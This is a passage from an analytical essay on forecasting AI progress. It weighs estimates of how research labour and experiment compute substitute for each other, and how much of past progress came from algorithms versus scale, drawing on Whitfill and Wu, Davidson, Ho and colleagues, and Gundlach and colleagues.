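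Mertens and colleagues measure the return on training runs, but the idea production equation requires the return on research, so these figures can't replace those of Besiroglu and colleagues. The developer effects may reflect lasting differences in the quality of research staff, but they don't show what hiring more researchers would achieve.

Evidence on research labour is scarce, so the forecasting model *GATE* bases its exponent on research effort on an estimate of about 0.4 for programmers' work on the chess engine Stockfish, where the data were by far the best. It multiplies this by 0.35, because research labour rises less than in proportion to spending, to get 0.14. With that exponent, doubling the research budget would speed up software progress by 10%. With an exponent of 1, the upper end of GATE's range, it would double the speed. The width of this range reflects the state of current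 knowledge better than the central estimate does.

### Inputs that grow together

Compute and research staff tend to rise together, which limits how much extra years of data would help to separate their effects. Suppose a company triples its compute and doubles its research staff every year, while its output grows by 50% a year. Elasticities of 0.10 for compute and 0.43 for labour fit this history as well as 0.30 and 0.11 do, and no amount of data from the period can show which pair is right. If compute then stops growing but hiring continues at the same rate, output grows by 34% a year under the first pair and 8% under the second.

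Statisticians call this problem collinearity. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb that separating the effects of two explanatory variables with a correlation of ρ takes 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many observations as it would if the variables were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.99, it takes about fifty times as many.

In US productivity data from 1948 to 2014, compiled by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, the logarithms of research effort and of the existing level of productivity had a correlation of 0.974. The 67 annual observations were therefore about as informative as three would be if the two variables were uncorrelated. The estimated exponent on research effort, λ, was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. The exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, β, was 5.42, with a standard error of 2.51.

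The ratio of the two, λ/β, was estimated much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is positive. The data only weakly supported that condition, since a test of whether research effort had any effect gave a p-value of 0.13, short of the usual standard of significance. Erdil and colleagues argue that any measure of research input should pass this test before forecasters rely on it, and report that often none does. The ratio is enough for extending steady growth, but forecasting what happens when compute growth slows and hiring doesn't requires the separate elasticities of compute and labour.

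### Inputs that follow success

Besiroglu and colleagues compared laboratories within the same year, which avoids much of the shared growth over time. Such comparisons have a different problem because managers choose their inputs and buy more of them when they expect success, as the economists Jacob Marschak and William Andrews described in 1944.

Suppose the true compute elasticity is 0.2. Two teams are the same size, but one has a better idea that makes its research 50% more productive, so its managers give it four times as much compute as the other team. Its output is 1.5 × 4^0.2, or about 1.98 times that of the other team. An analyst who sees the compute but not the quality of the idea would calculate an elasticity of ln(1.98)/ln(4), or 0.49, more than twice the true value.

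If managers expand both inputs when a team has a promising idea, the estimates of how output responds to each input will usually be too high. The bias may be larger for compute, because a company can rent chips faster than it can recruit good researchers. A measure of human capital accounts for some differences between teams, but a team's publication record can't show how promising its latest idea is. In the study by Besiroglu and colleagues, this bias would raise the estimated compute elasticity while errors in measuring compute would lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

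Douglas and Verstyuk cite this problem as a reason not to estimate α by regression. Estimating α from budget shares avoids the problem, but assumes that managers already know what each input is worth. Whitfill and Wu also rely on firms' choices when they estimate substitution between compute and labour from how the ratio of the two changes with their relative prices.

An experiment would avoid both assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, so that teams with promising ideas don't get more of either. They concede that this would be expensive, and suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. A company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both, which would be cheaper still. The answers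 would be opinions, but the third would show whether managers expect constant returns to scale, which the budget method assumes.

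## Whether researchers can substitute for compute

Output elasticities apply to small changes in inputs, but AI systems that do research could increase labour tenfold or a hundredfold while compute hardly grows. How much that would speed up research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

The table shows a company's new research output as a multiple of the old one under the CES function when its research labour grows and its experiment compute stays the same. If both inputs are measured relative to their starting levels, compute's weight γ equals its output elasticity at the start. A weight of 0.7 fits the budgets of Z.ai and MiniMax.

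| σ | Labour × 10, γ = 0.5 | Labour × 10, γ = 0.7 | Labour × 100, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 13.7 |

With σ at 0.5, for example, the figure in the middle column is 1/(0.7 + 0.3/10) = 1.37, and unlimited labour would raise it only to 1/0.7 = 1.43. Fixed compute slows research even when σ is 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute's share of research spending between 0.59 and 0.75, with a central figure of 0.67. At that central figure, output rises with about the cube root of labour, so a company would need about eight times as much labour to double its research speed.

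### Inferring σ from companies' choices

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu used this idea to estimate σ from 27 annual observations of four developers through 2024: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. (The periods they list add up to only 25 years.) They calculated the price of compute in dollars per FLOP from the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

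They assume that a company chooses experiment compute, K, and human labour, H, to reach its target research effort at the lowest cost. With compute at a price of r per unit and labour at w, the CES function then gives

w/r = ((1−γ)/γ)·(K/H)^(1/σ)

Raising both sides to the power σ, rearranging and taking logarithms gives an equation that a regression can estimate:

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + σ·ln(γ/(1−γ))

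With a separate intercept for each company, the estimated slope, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per person, so on this evidence compute and labour are strong substitutes.

This equation assumes that a FLOP of experiments is as useful as it ever was. It may not be, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and experiments may have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

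n = x·K/C

C is training compute, and x describes how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Each experiment takes C/x units of compute and costs r·C/x. Putting n in place of K and this cost in place of r gives

ln(n/H) = σ·ln(w·x/(r·C)) + σ·ln(γ/(1−γ))

Since ln n = ln x + ln K − ln C, this becomes

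ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1−σ)·ln C + constant

Adding one variable, training compute, to the regression lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more frontier experiments.

Both standard errors rise, to 0.66 and 0.42, when Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in their data. The 95% interval for the frontier-experiments estimate then extends up to about 0.7.

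### Why the two estimates disagree

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same. Over the same period, a company increases its staff fivefold and its training and experiment compute 2,000-fold each. Compute per person has risen 400-fold in response to a tenfold change in relative prices, so σ appears to be ln 400/ln 10, or 2.6.

A frontier experiment, however, now takes 2,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 200 times as much. The company can still run as many experiments as before, but it has five times as many people, so experiments per person have fallen to a fifth. By this calculation σ is ln 5/ln 200, or 0.3. The same purchases can therefore be described either as buying far more compute as it became cheaper or as cutting back relatively little on frontier experiments as they became much more expensive.

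### The fixed ratio of experiments to training

Whitfill and Wu set experiment compute at a third of training compute throughout, so the number of frontier experiments never changes in these data. They acknowledge that their frontier-experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

A line of algebra shows how serious the problem is. Putting K = C/3 into the frontier-experiments equation, subtracting ln C from both sides and reversing the signs gives

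ln H = −σ·ln(w/r) + σ·ln C + constant

A least-squares regression gives exactly the same σ from relative prices with this equation as with the original one, so the estimate contains no information about experiments. It shows that companies with a given amount of training compute did not have fewer staff when labour was more expensive relative to compute.

The estimate could be near zero because experiments and researchers are complements, because investors funded rapid hiring whatever the wage, or because the headcounts include product staff. Errors in the price data would also push it towards zero, particularly once training compute has accounted for most of the upward trend in headcount. The regression's R² of 0.98 is not reassuring, since training compute is on both sides of the equation.

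Whitfill and Wu offer one reason to prefer the frontier-experiments version. They argue that if the raw-compute equation were correct, adding training compute to it should not change the estimate of σ. But they measure experiment compute as training compute divided by three, so controlling for training compute removes most of the variation that the regression is meant to explain. The estimate would therefore probably change even if the raw-compute equation were correct.

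If the true ratio of experiment to training compute rose as compute became cheaper, assuming a fixed ratio biases the estimate of σ downwards. For the true σ to be 0.7 rather than the estimated −0.1, the ratio would have to rise about sixfold for every tenfold rise in the price of labour relative to compute, among years with the same training compute.

The later evidence makes a change of that size believable. Denain and Wu's estimates of spending shares imply ratios of 9.4 at OpenAI, 7.1 at Z.ai and 3.4 at MiniMax, all at least ten times the assumed one-third. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for the OLMo 3 family of open models.

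Separate intercepts for each company account for lasting differences between companies, but not for changes over time. The ratio at OpenAI has probably changed, since the company's total compute kept growing while GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu's estimates cover only one period per company, so they can't replace the missing series.

### How much weight the raw-compute estimate deserves

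Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
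| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A boom in AI research could raise wages and compute use together. To account for this, the estimate in the last row uses only the variation in relative prices that local pay for skilled workers can predict.

Whitfill and Wu describe all their results as qualitatively similar, but two of the raw-compute estimates differ. Using only data since 2020, the estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is less than one standard error above 1. With the other method of calculating compute prices, σ falls below 1, which would make compute and labour complements. Because the result depends on how compute prices are calculated, it is weak support for strong substitution. The standard errors are probably also too small, because they are clustered by company and there are only four companies.

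The raw-compute estimate may also be too high, because researchers discovered during these years that larger models work better, which gave companies a reason to buy compute whatever its price. If the true σ were 0.7, cheaper compute would explain a fivefold increase for the company in the example, which increased its compute per person 400-fold. The other factor of 80 could come from a rise in γ as compute became more useful. The regression holds γ constant, so it would attribute the whole increase to cheaper compute.

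Better algorithms have a similar effect if they let researchers run the same experiment with less compute. If algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold in the example, effective compute per person grew 4,000-fold while its relative price fell 100-fold, and σ is 1.8 instead of 2.6. The frontier-experiments version doesn't need this correction, because efficiency gains apply equally to the experiments and the training run, and so cancel out.

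The raw-compute estimate is therefore probably too high, and the frontier-experiments estimate may be too low. Neither result rules out a σ close to 1.

### The case that ideas need tests at scale

In machine learning, researchers often can't tell which ideas work until they test them. Careful planning saves compute, but once every experiment is well designed, more planning adds little. If ideas also get harder to find, each new one takes more experiments than the last, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would slow down however many researchers it had.

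The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour in US manufacturing is 0.7. Epoch AI argued that if σ were similar in AI research, a speed-up driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

In his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson translated each value of σ into a maximum speed for research. If compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit, output under the CES function approaches γ^(σ/(σ−1)) times its starting level, where γ is the weight on compute. Davidson weights compute and labour equally (γ = 0.5). The table also uses 0.34, which Besiroglu and colleagues found for computer vision, and 0.7, which comes from AI companies' budgets.

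| σ | Maximum speed-up, γ = 0.34 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 0.83 | 220 | 32 | 5.9 |
| 0.87 | 1,300 | 102 | 11 |

Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, so he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This range depends on putting equal weights on compute and labour. If compute's weight is 0.7, σ has to be above 0.9 for the maximum to reach 30. He bases his judgement of the maximum on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, make every part of the software more efficient and think much harder about what to test. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options, so manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research.

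Davidson also objects to extrapolating the manufacturing estimate so far. The ratio of labour to capital in such studies often varies only about twofold, while automated research could raise labour by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that he cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

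Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that firms eventually invent production methods suited to whichever input is abundant. Davidson thinks that AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. He credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with an extreme example in which unlimited AI researchers do the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads. This would be extremely wasteful, but labour would replace compute entirely, so σ can't be below 1 for every possible amount of labour.

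Davidson concedes that bottlenecks could still matter later on, but he describes the difference between a σ of 0.83 and one close to 1 as small until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. With equal weights on labour and compute, though, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research about 10 times if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if it is 1, a threefold difference that a forecaster should not ignore.

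### What strong complementarity implies about the past

The history of AI research is a better test than manufacturing because its inputs have changed so much. Suppose that since 2012 experiment compute has grown 100,000,000-fold and research labour 1,000-fold, so compute per researcher has grown 100,000-fold. These numbers are rough, but the argument doesn't depend on precise ones.

Under a CES function, the ratio of compute's output elasticity to labour's changes in proportion to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ). With σ at 0.7, this ratio would have fallen by a factor of about 140 since 2012. If the two elasticities were equal in 2012, compute's share of their total would now be 0.7%, and a cost-minimising company would spend less than 1% of its research budget on compute. Z.ai and MiniMax spend about 70%. If compute's share is 70% today, it must have been above 99% in 2012, and hiring another researcher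 then would have added almost nothing to output.

This is strong evidence against a fixed CES function with a low σ for raw compute. One could keep the low σ by assuming that γ rose as researchers learned to use larger machines, but then the function has changed a great deal within fifteen years, and there is little reason to trust it to predict the effect of the next jump in labour.

The argument is much weaker if the input is frontier experiments. Training runs have grown along with compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments may not have changed much. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, but that algorithmic progress didn't slow down. If σ were zero, it should have slowed. Either the growing number of researchers made up for having fewer experiments, or researchers learned to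 draw conclusions from smaller experiments, which would mean that x rose.

At OpenAI, the decline may since have reversed. Epoch AI's estimate of $4.5 billion for OpenAI's other R&D compute in 2024 would pay for about 13 runs the size of GPT-4.5, at $346 million each. If runs 1% of that size are large enough to be informative, the same budget would pay for about 1,300. The number of useful experiments therefore depends as much on how large a run must be to be informative as on the budget.

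The frontier version is harder to defend once we imagine a company with as much compute as OpenAI, but with researchers who think at a tenth of the speed. If this company would progress far more slowly than OpenAI, faster thinking is valuable up to the speed of today's researchers, and it would be a strange coincidence if the benefit stopped there. A sceptic can answer that the slow company would leave many of its chips idle, whereas researchers at real companies complain that they don't have enough compute. That shows compute is scarce now, but not that more labour would add little.

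The forum post *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that a CES function only describes how inputs combine in a single period. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. A low σ would then limit how much extra labour helps this year, but not necessarily how far research can go over several years. This gain disappears, however, if experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs to remain useful.

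### Evidence and proposed experiments since 2025

Forecasting models still rely on judgement for σ. The AI Futures model sets σ between coding labour and experiment compute at about 0.87. Its 90% interval for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out experiment compute but notes that it could be a strong complement to research labour.

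Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, reviewed the evidence in September 2026. The only estimate of σ they listed was Whitfill and Wu's, which they called inconclusive. They also wrote that nobody knows whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. The two regressions differ in whether they assume it does.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI presumably thought the extra labour was worth more than the experiments it displaced. But the amount of compute could still be small if the initial share was tiny, and the choice is evidence only about the value of labour at today's levels, not after a further tenfold increase.

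Ho and Whitfill want researchers to measure the bottleneck directly, by giving teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each team discovers. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. This test would provide evidence on x, the number the frontier-experiments argument depends on most. A full test needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few organisations could carry it out.

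Larger changes in inputs would make it easier to distinguish between values of σ, both in any such study and in the survey of managers that Cunningham and colleagues propose. With equal weights, doubling the researchers alone makes research 33% faster if σ is 0.5 and 46% faster if σ is 2. No manager could reliably tell these apart, and a randomised trial would need a great many teams to do so. With ten times the researchers, which is realistic only with AI labour, research would be 1.8 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times as fast if σ is 2.

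## Separating extra compute from better algorithms

Forecasters infer algorithmic efficiency from the improvement in AI models that remains after they account for extra training compute. Economists do the same for whole economies, where the Solow residual, named after Robert Solow, is the growth that inputs can't explain.

Effective compute is training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, so

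growth factor of A = growth factor of effective compute ÷ growth factor of C

Suppose this year's models perform as well as last year's methods would have with 12 times last year's compute. If developers used only four times as much, algorithmic progress accounts for the remaining factor of three. The forecaster therefore needs accurate figures for training compute and a curve showing how the old methods would have performed with more compute.

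### Reading algorithmic progress from the date

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that curve from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Each model had a loss on text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank. They started from the usual scaling law for N parameters and D tokens of data, and let both terms shrink with the publication date, t, in years:

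loss = a·N^(−x)·e^(−u·t) + b·D^(−y)·e^(−v·t)

The model omits the lower limit on loss because the data were insufficient to estimate it precisely. A year of progress has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(u/x) in the first term and D by e^(v/y) in the second. Training compute is about 6·N·D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at a continuous rate of u/x + v/y per year.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. In their preferred version, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months (2.7-fold growth a year), with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year).

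Ho and colleagues' estimates, extended over 2014 to 2023, imply that better algorithms had the same effect as 22,000 times more compute. Training compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold, and compute supplied a little under 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. They also divided up the fall in loss, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, larger models and datasets account for 81% of the improvement and efficiency for 19%.

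The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000. Researchers also tended to scale up their models and improve their methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

### Faster estimates since 2025

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which developed the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, uses benchmark scores instead of loss. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, compares such estimates and adds his own best guess.

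| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest models to reach a score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | — |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

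The ranges are wide, and they understate the disagreement. Other methods applied to the same benchmark data give 10× and 20×. Recalculating the 2024 study's interval with updated data widened it to 1.5× to 64×.

Comparing two models released close together can give a badly wrong estimate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, training efficiency would grow about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year. A comparison over a longer period is more believable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, and Epoch AI converts that improvement into an efficiency gain of two to five times a year.

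MIRI also measures something different from Ho and colleagues. A small company can catch up with little compute by training on the output of a leading model, but the leader can't get ahead of its own best model that way. Choosing the model that used the least training compute at each level of capability also favours models whose compute the forecaster has underestimated. A rate of 60× may describe how quickly followers can catch up, but it is too high for predicting when the leading developer will reach a new level.

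### What else the date picks up

Ho and colleagues' equation treats any improvement in loss over the years that doesn't come from N or D as algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Researchers may also have gradually adopted test procedures that make their models look better than they are, although Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the gain.

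*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by Beren Millidge, proposes separate terms for compute, algorithms and data. It argues from experience that data accounts for much of what forecasters credit to algorithms. Spending on data partly supports this. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. But some studies tried to exclude synthetic data and models trained on other models' output, and still found fast progress.

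Distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's output, also shows how uncounted compute can look like better algorithms. DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. A forecaster who counts only DistilBERT's own training would see a 33-fold gain in efficiency at nearly the same performance. But DistilBERT couldn't have been trained without BERT, and training both took 103% of the compute of training BERT alone.

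Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem at the frontier. Suppose a developer's models improve over two years by as much as a 144-fold increase in compute would have improved them under the old methods, or 12-fold a year. Pretraining compute grows from 1 × 10^25 to 16 × 10^25 FLOP, or fourfold a year, so a forecaster who counts only pretraining concludes that algorithms improved threefold a year. But the developer also increased its reinforcement learning compute from almost nothing to 20 × 10^25 FLOP. Total training compute therefore grew 36-fold, or sixfold a year, and algorithms improved only twofold a year.

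The table shows how the answer changes with the compute figure when effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

| Growth of training compute per year | Implied algorithmic progress per year | Doubling time of efficiency | Efficiency gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4× | 6 months | 1,024× |
| 4× | 3× | 7.6 months | 243× |
| 6× | 2× | 12 months | 32× |

Doubling the estimated growth of compute from 3× to 6× halves the yearly algorithmic rate and cuts the five-year gain by a factor of 32. The example treats a FLOP of reinforcement learning as equal to a FLOP of pretraining, which nobody has established. Public data on compute for post-training (everything after pretraining) are too sparse to test it.

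The 12-fold figure is uncertain too, because it depends on how much compute alone improves a model. Suppose scores on an index rise by 10.8 points a year. If ten times as much compute adds 10 points, effective compute grows 10^1.08-fold, or 12-fold, a year. If it adds 12 points, effective compute grows only 7.9-fold. With compute growing fourfold a year, the estimate of algorithmic progress drops from 3× to 2× a year.

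Differences between developers can bias estimates of algorithmic progress. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, a regression will attribute the effects of both to compute, and the estimate will be too low. If developers with little compute make up for it with better methods, the estimate will be too high. Parker Whitfill argued that the bias could be large in either direction. According to Epoch AI, the true rate of algorithmic progress could be as low as one-ninth of the 2024 estimate. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

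Separating the effects of extra compute and better algorithms requires compute figures. Without them, we can't tell whether the faster fall in OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses in 2026 came from larger training runs, better methods or, as gw suggests for OpenAI, both.

### Innovations that work better at scale

Effective compute assumes that an innovation gives the same saving in small and large training runs. If the saving depends on how much compute a developer uses, the measure would be flawed even with perfect compute figures.

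*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT first posted in November 2025, tests this assumption by experiment. The team took a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, the components reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

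Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The total came to about 76, far short of 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters, to see whether the gap widened. After subtracting the lower limit on loss, they found

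LSTM: loss ∝ C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss ∝ C^(−0.093)

An LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two, so it grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. When the team gave the Transformer older components, its exponent only changed from −0.093 to −0.089, so most of the difference in exponents came from the switch to the Transformer.

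The way developers divide compute between parameters and data is another innovation that depends on scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after their model. Gundlach and colleagues used published scaling laws to calculate the savings. They assumed that developers had followed each recommendation in turn, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

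When the estimates are extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching to the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, which implies that efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the two innovations whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

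The two innovations' share of the total is more reliable than the total itself. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the fit at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860, but the two innovations still account for most of the total. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs, so better settings for large ones might narrow the gap.

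Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the first version of the paper, which extrapolated to 2025, to show what would have happened without larger training runs. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. With every run held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, almost entirely because of the Transformer, and doubled about every 13 months.

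The paper may understate the role of scale. It gives mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of 2×, but Forethought cites studies that estimate gains of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ in size, but both gains grow with compute. Other methods may lose value at scale. Forethought also cites a study which found that filtering training data helps small runs but eventually becomes harmful as compute grows.

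Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion with less evidence. His team at the University of Chicago tested individual methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three methods that help at every scale together made training 3.5 times as efficient. One of them, FlashAttention, speeds up training without reducing the number of calculations, so it should not count as a saving in FLOP. Josephson used the literature to estimate the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale, and guessed that innovations that depend on compute account for perhaps 99% of the total historical effect. The team relied partly on the literature to sort methods into these two groups, and did not test each one at several scales.

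The strongest evidence against scale as the main explanation is Epoch AI's observation, in an early 2026 essay, that capabilities had improved over the previous year although training compute had grown little. Better data can explain that improvement, but an innovation that needs ever larger training runs can't. Scale may therefore explain much of the progress up to 2023 and less of what followed.

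### When the two factors can't be multiplied

If the benefit of an algorithm grows with compute, A is a function of C, and effective compute is C·A(C). Growth in effective compute then no longer divides cleanly into extra compute and better algorithms.

The measured rate also depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year, during a period when nobody discovers anything new. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

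This can cause a large error when compute growth changes. Suppose that, measured against LSTMs, effective compute grows twelvefold a year while training compute grows fourfold. The usual accounting attributes the remaining factor of 3 to algorithms. If growth in training compute then falls to twofold a year, a forecaster who keeps that factor predicts sixfold growth in effective compute (2 × 3).

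With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, fourfold compute alone raises effective compute by 4^1.39, or about 6.9-fold, which leaves a factor of only about 1.75 for new discoveries. If compute instead grows twofold, effective compute grows 2^1.39 × 1.75, or about 4.6-fold. A forecaster who multiplies the two original factors therefore overestimates effective compute by 30% after one year and by a factor of almost four after five.

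Ho and colleagues tested this possibility with versions of their equation in which the exponents changed over time. These versions predicted the held-out models almost as well as the preferred one. We therefore can't determine from their data whether algorithms improved by the same factor at every scale, which matters a great deal for a forecast in which compute growth slows.

### Davidson's reply

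Separating extra compute from better algorithms matters most for estimates of r, the returns to research effort, which forecasters often calculate from the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. If larger training runs inflated that rate, these estimates are too high for a future in which AI systems do research on a fixed amount of hardware.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues that the error is probably small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months by comparing new methods with their own recent ones. Both sides of the comparison then include the Transformer and other older innovations, so the growing benefits of those innovations cancel out. Only methods adopted since the last measurement can inflate the result, and compute has had little time to grow since then.

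The exponents for LSTMs and Transformers imply that, if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the growth in compute after the Transformer's discovery inflates its measured gain by a factor of 27 over six years, 1.7 over one year and 1.15 over three months.

Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains its best model on 1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10 × 10^25 FLOP to match the new model, so the usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of 10/3, or about 3.3. The company then uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model on 1 × 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

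Even this difference matters. The logarithm of 2.5 is 24% less than that of 3.3, so an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, and in many models progress on fixed hardware would accelerate if r were above 1. Measuring every three months would make the correction smaller, but outsiders don't know how often companies measure or which methods they compare.

Davidson's argument also doesn't fix the problem with estimates such as the one by Ho and colleagues, which comes from fitting a single trend to eleven years of models. His correction doesn't cover discoveries that researchers would never have made without large experiments, either.

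AI companies could settle much of this by regularly publishing both of Davidson's calculations. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million at the rental price and utilisation assumed earlier for GPT-4.5. A series of smaller runs might be enough to show whether the gain grows with scale. Repeating the comparison with the old training data would separate the effect of data from that of algorithms. Companies would also need to report the compute used for each stage of training and for any larger models that generated the data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 45% of its uncertainty about self-sustaining acceleration to the rate of efficiency progress, more than to any other parameter.

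Outside researchers could reduce the uncertainty about the past with much less compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, released in 2017. A run of 10^20 FLOP, about a thousand times larger than their largest LSTM runs, would take about 80 hours on a single H100 at 35% utilisation. LSTMs use such chips less efficiently, and researchers would need many runs to find good settings, but experiments at this scale would shorten the extrapolation to 2023 from five orders of magnitude of compute to about two.

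## Which input to model in most detail

A forecaster can't study every input equally closely. One who concentrates on compute will project chip production, electricity supply and company budgets, and may give labour a single growth rate. Whether that is sensible depends on what makes an input important. There are three candidates:

effect at the margin = output elasticity

contribution to past growth = output elasticity × past growth rate

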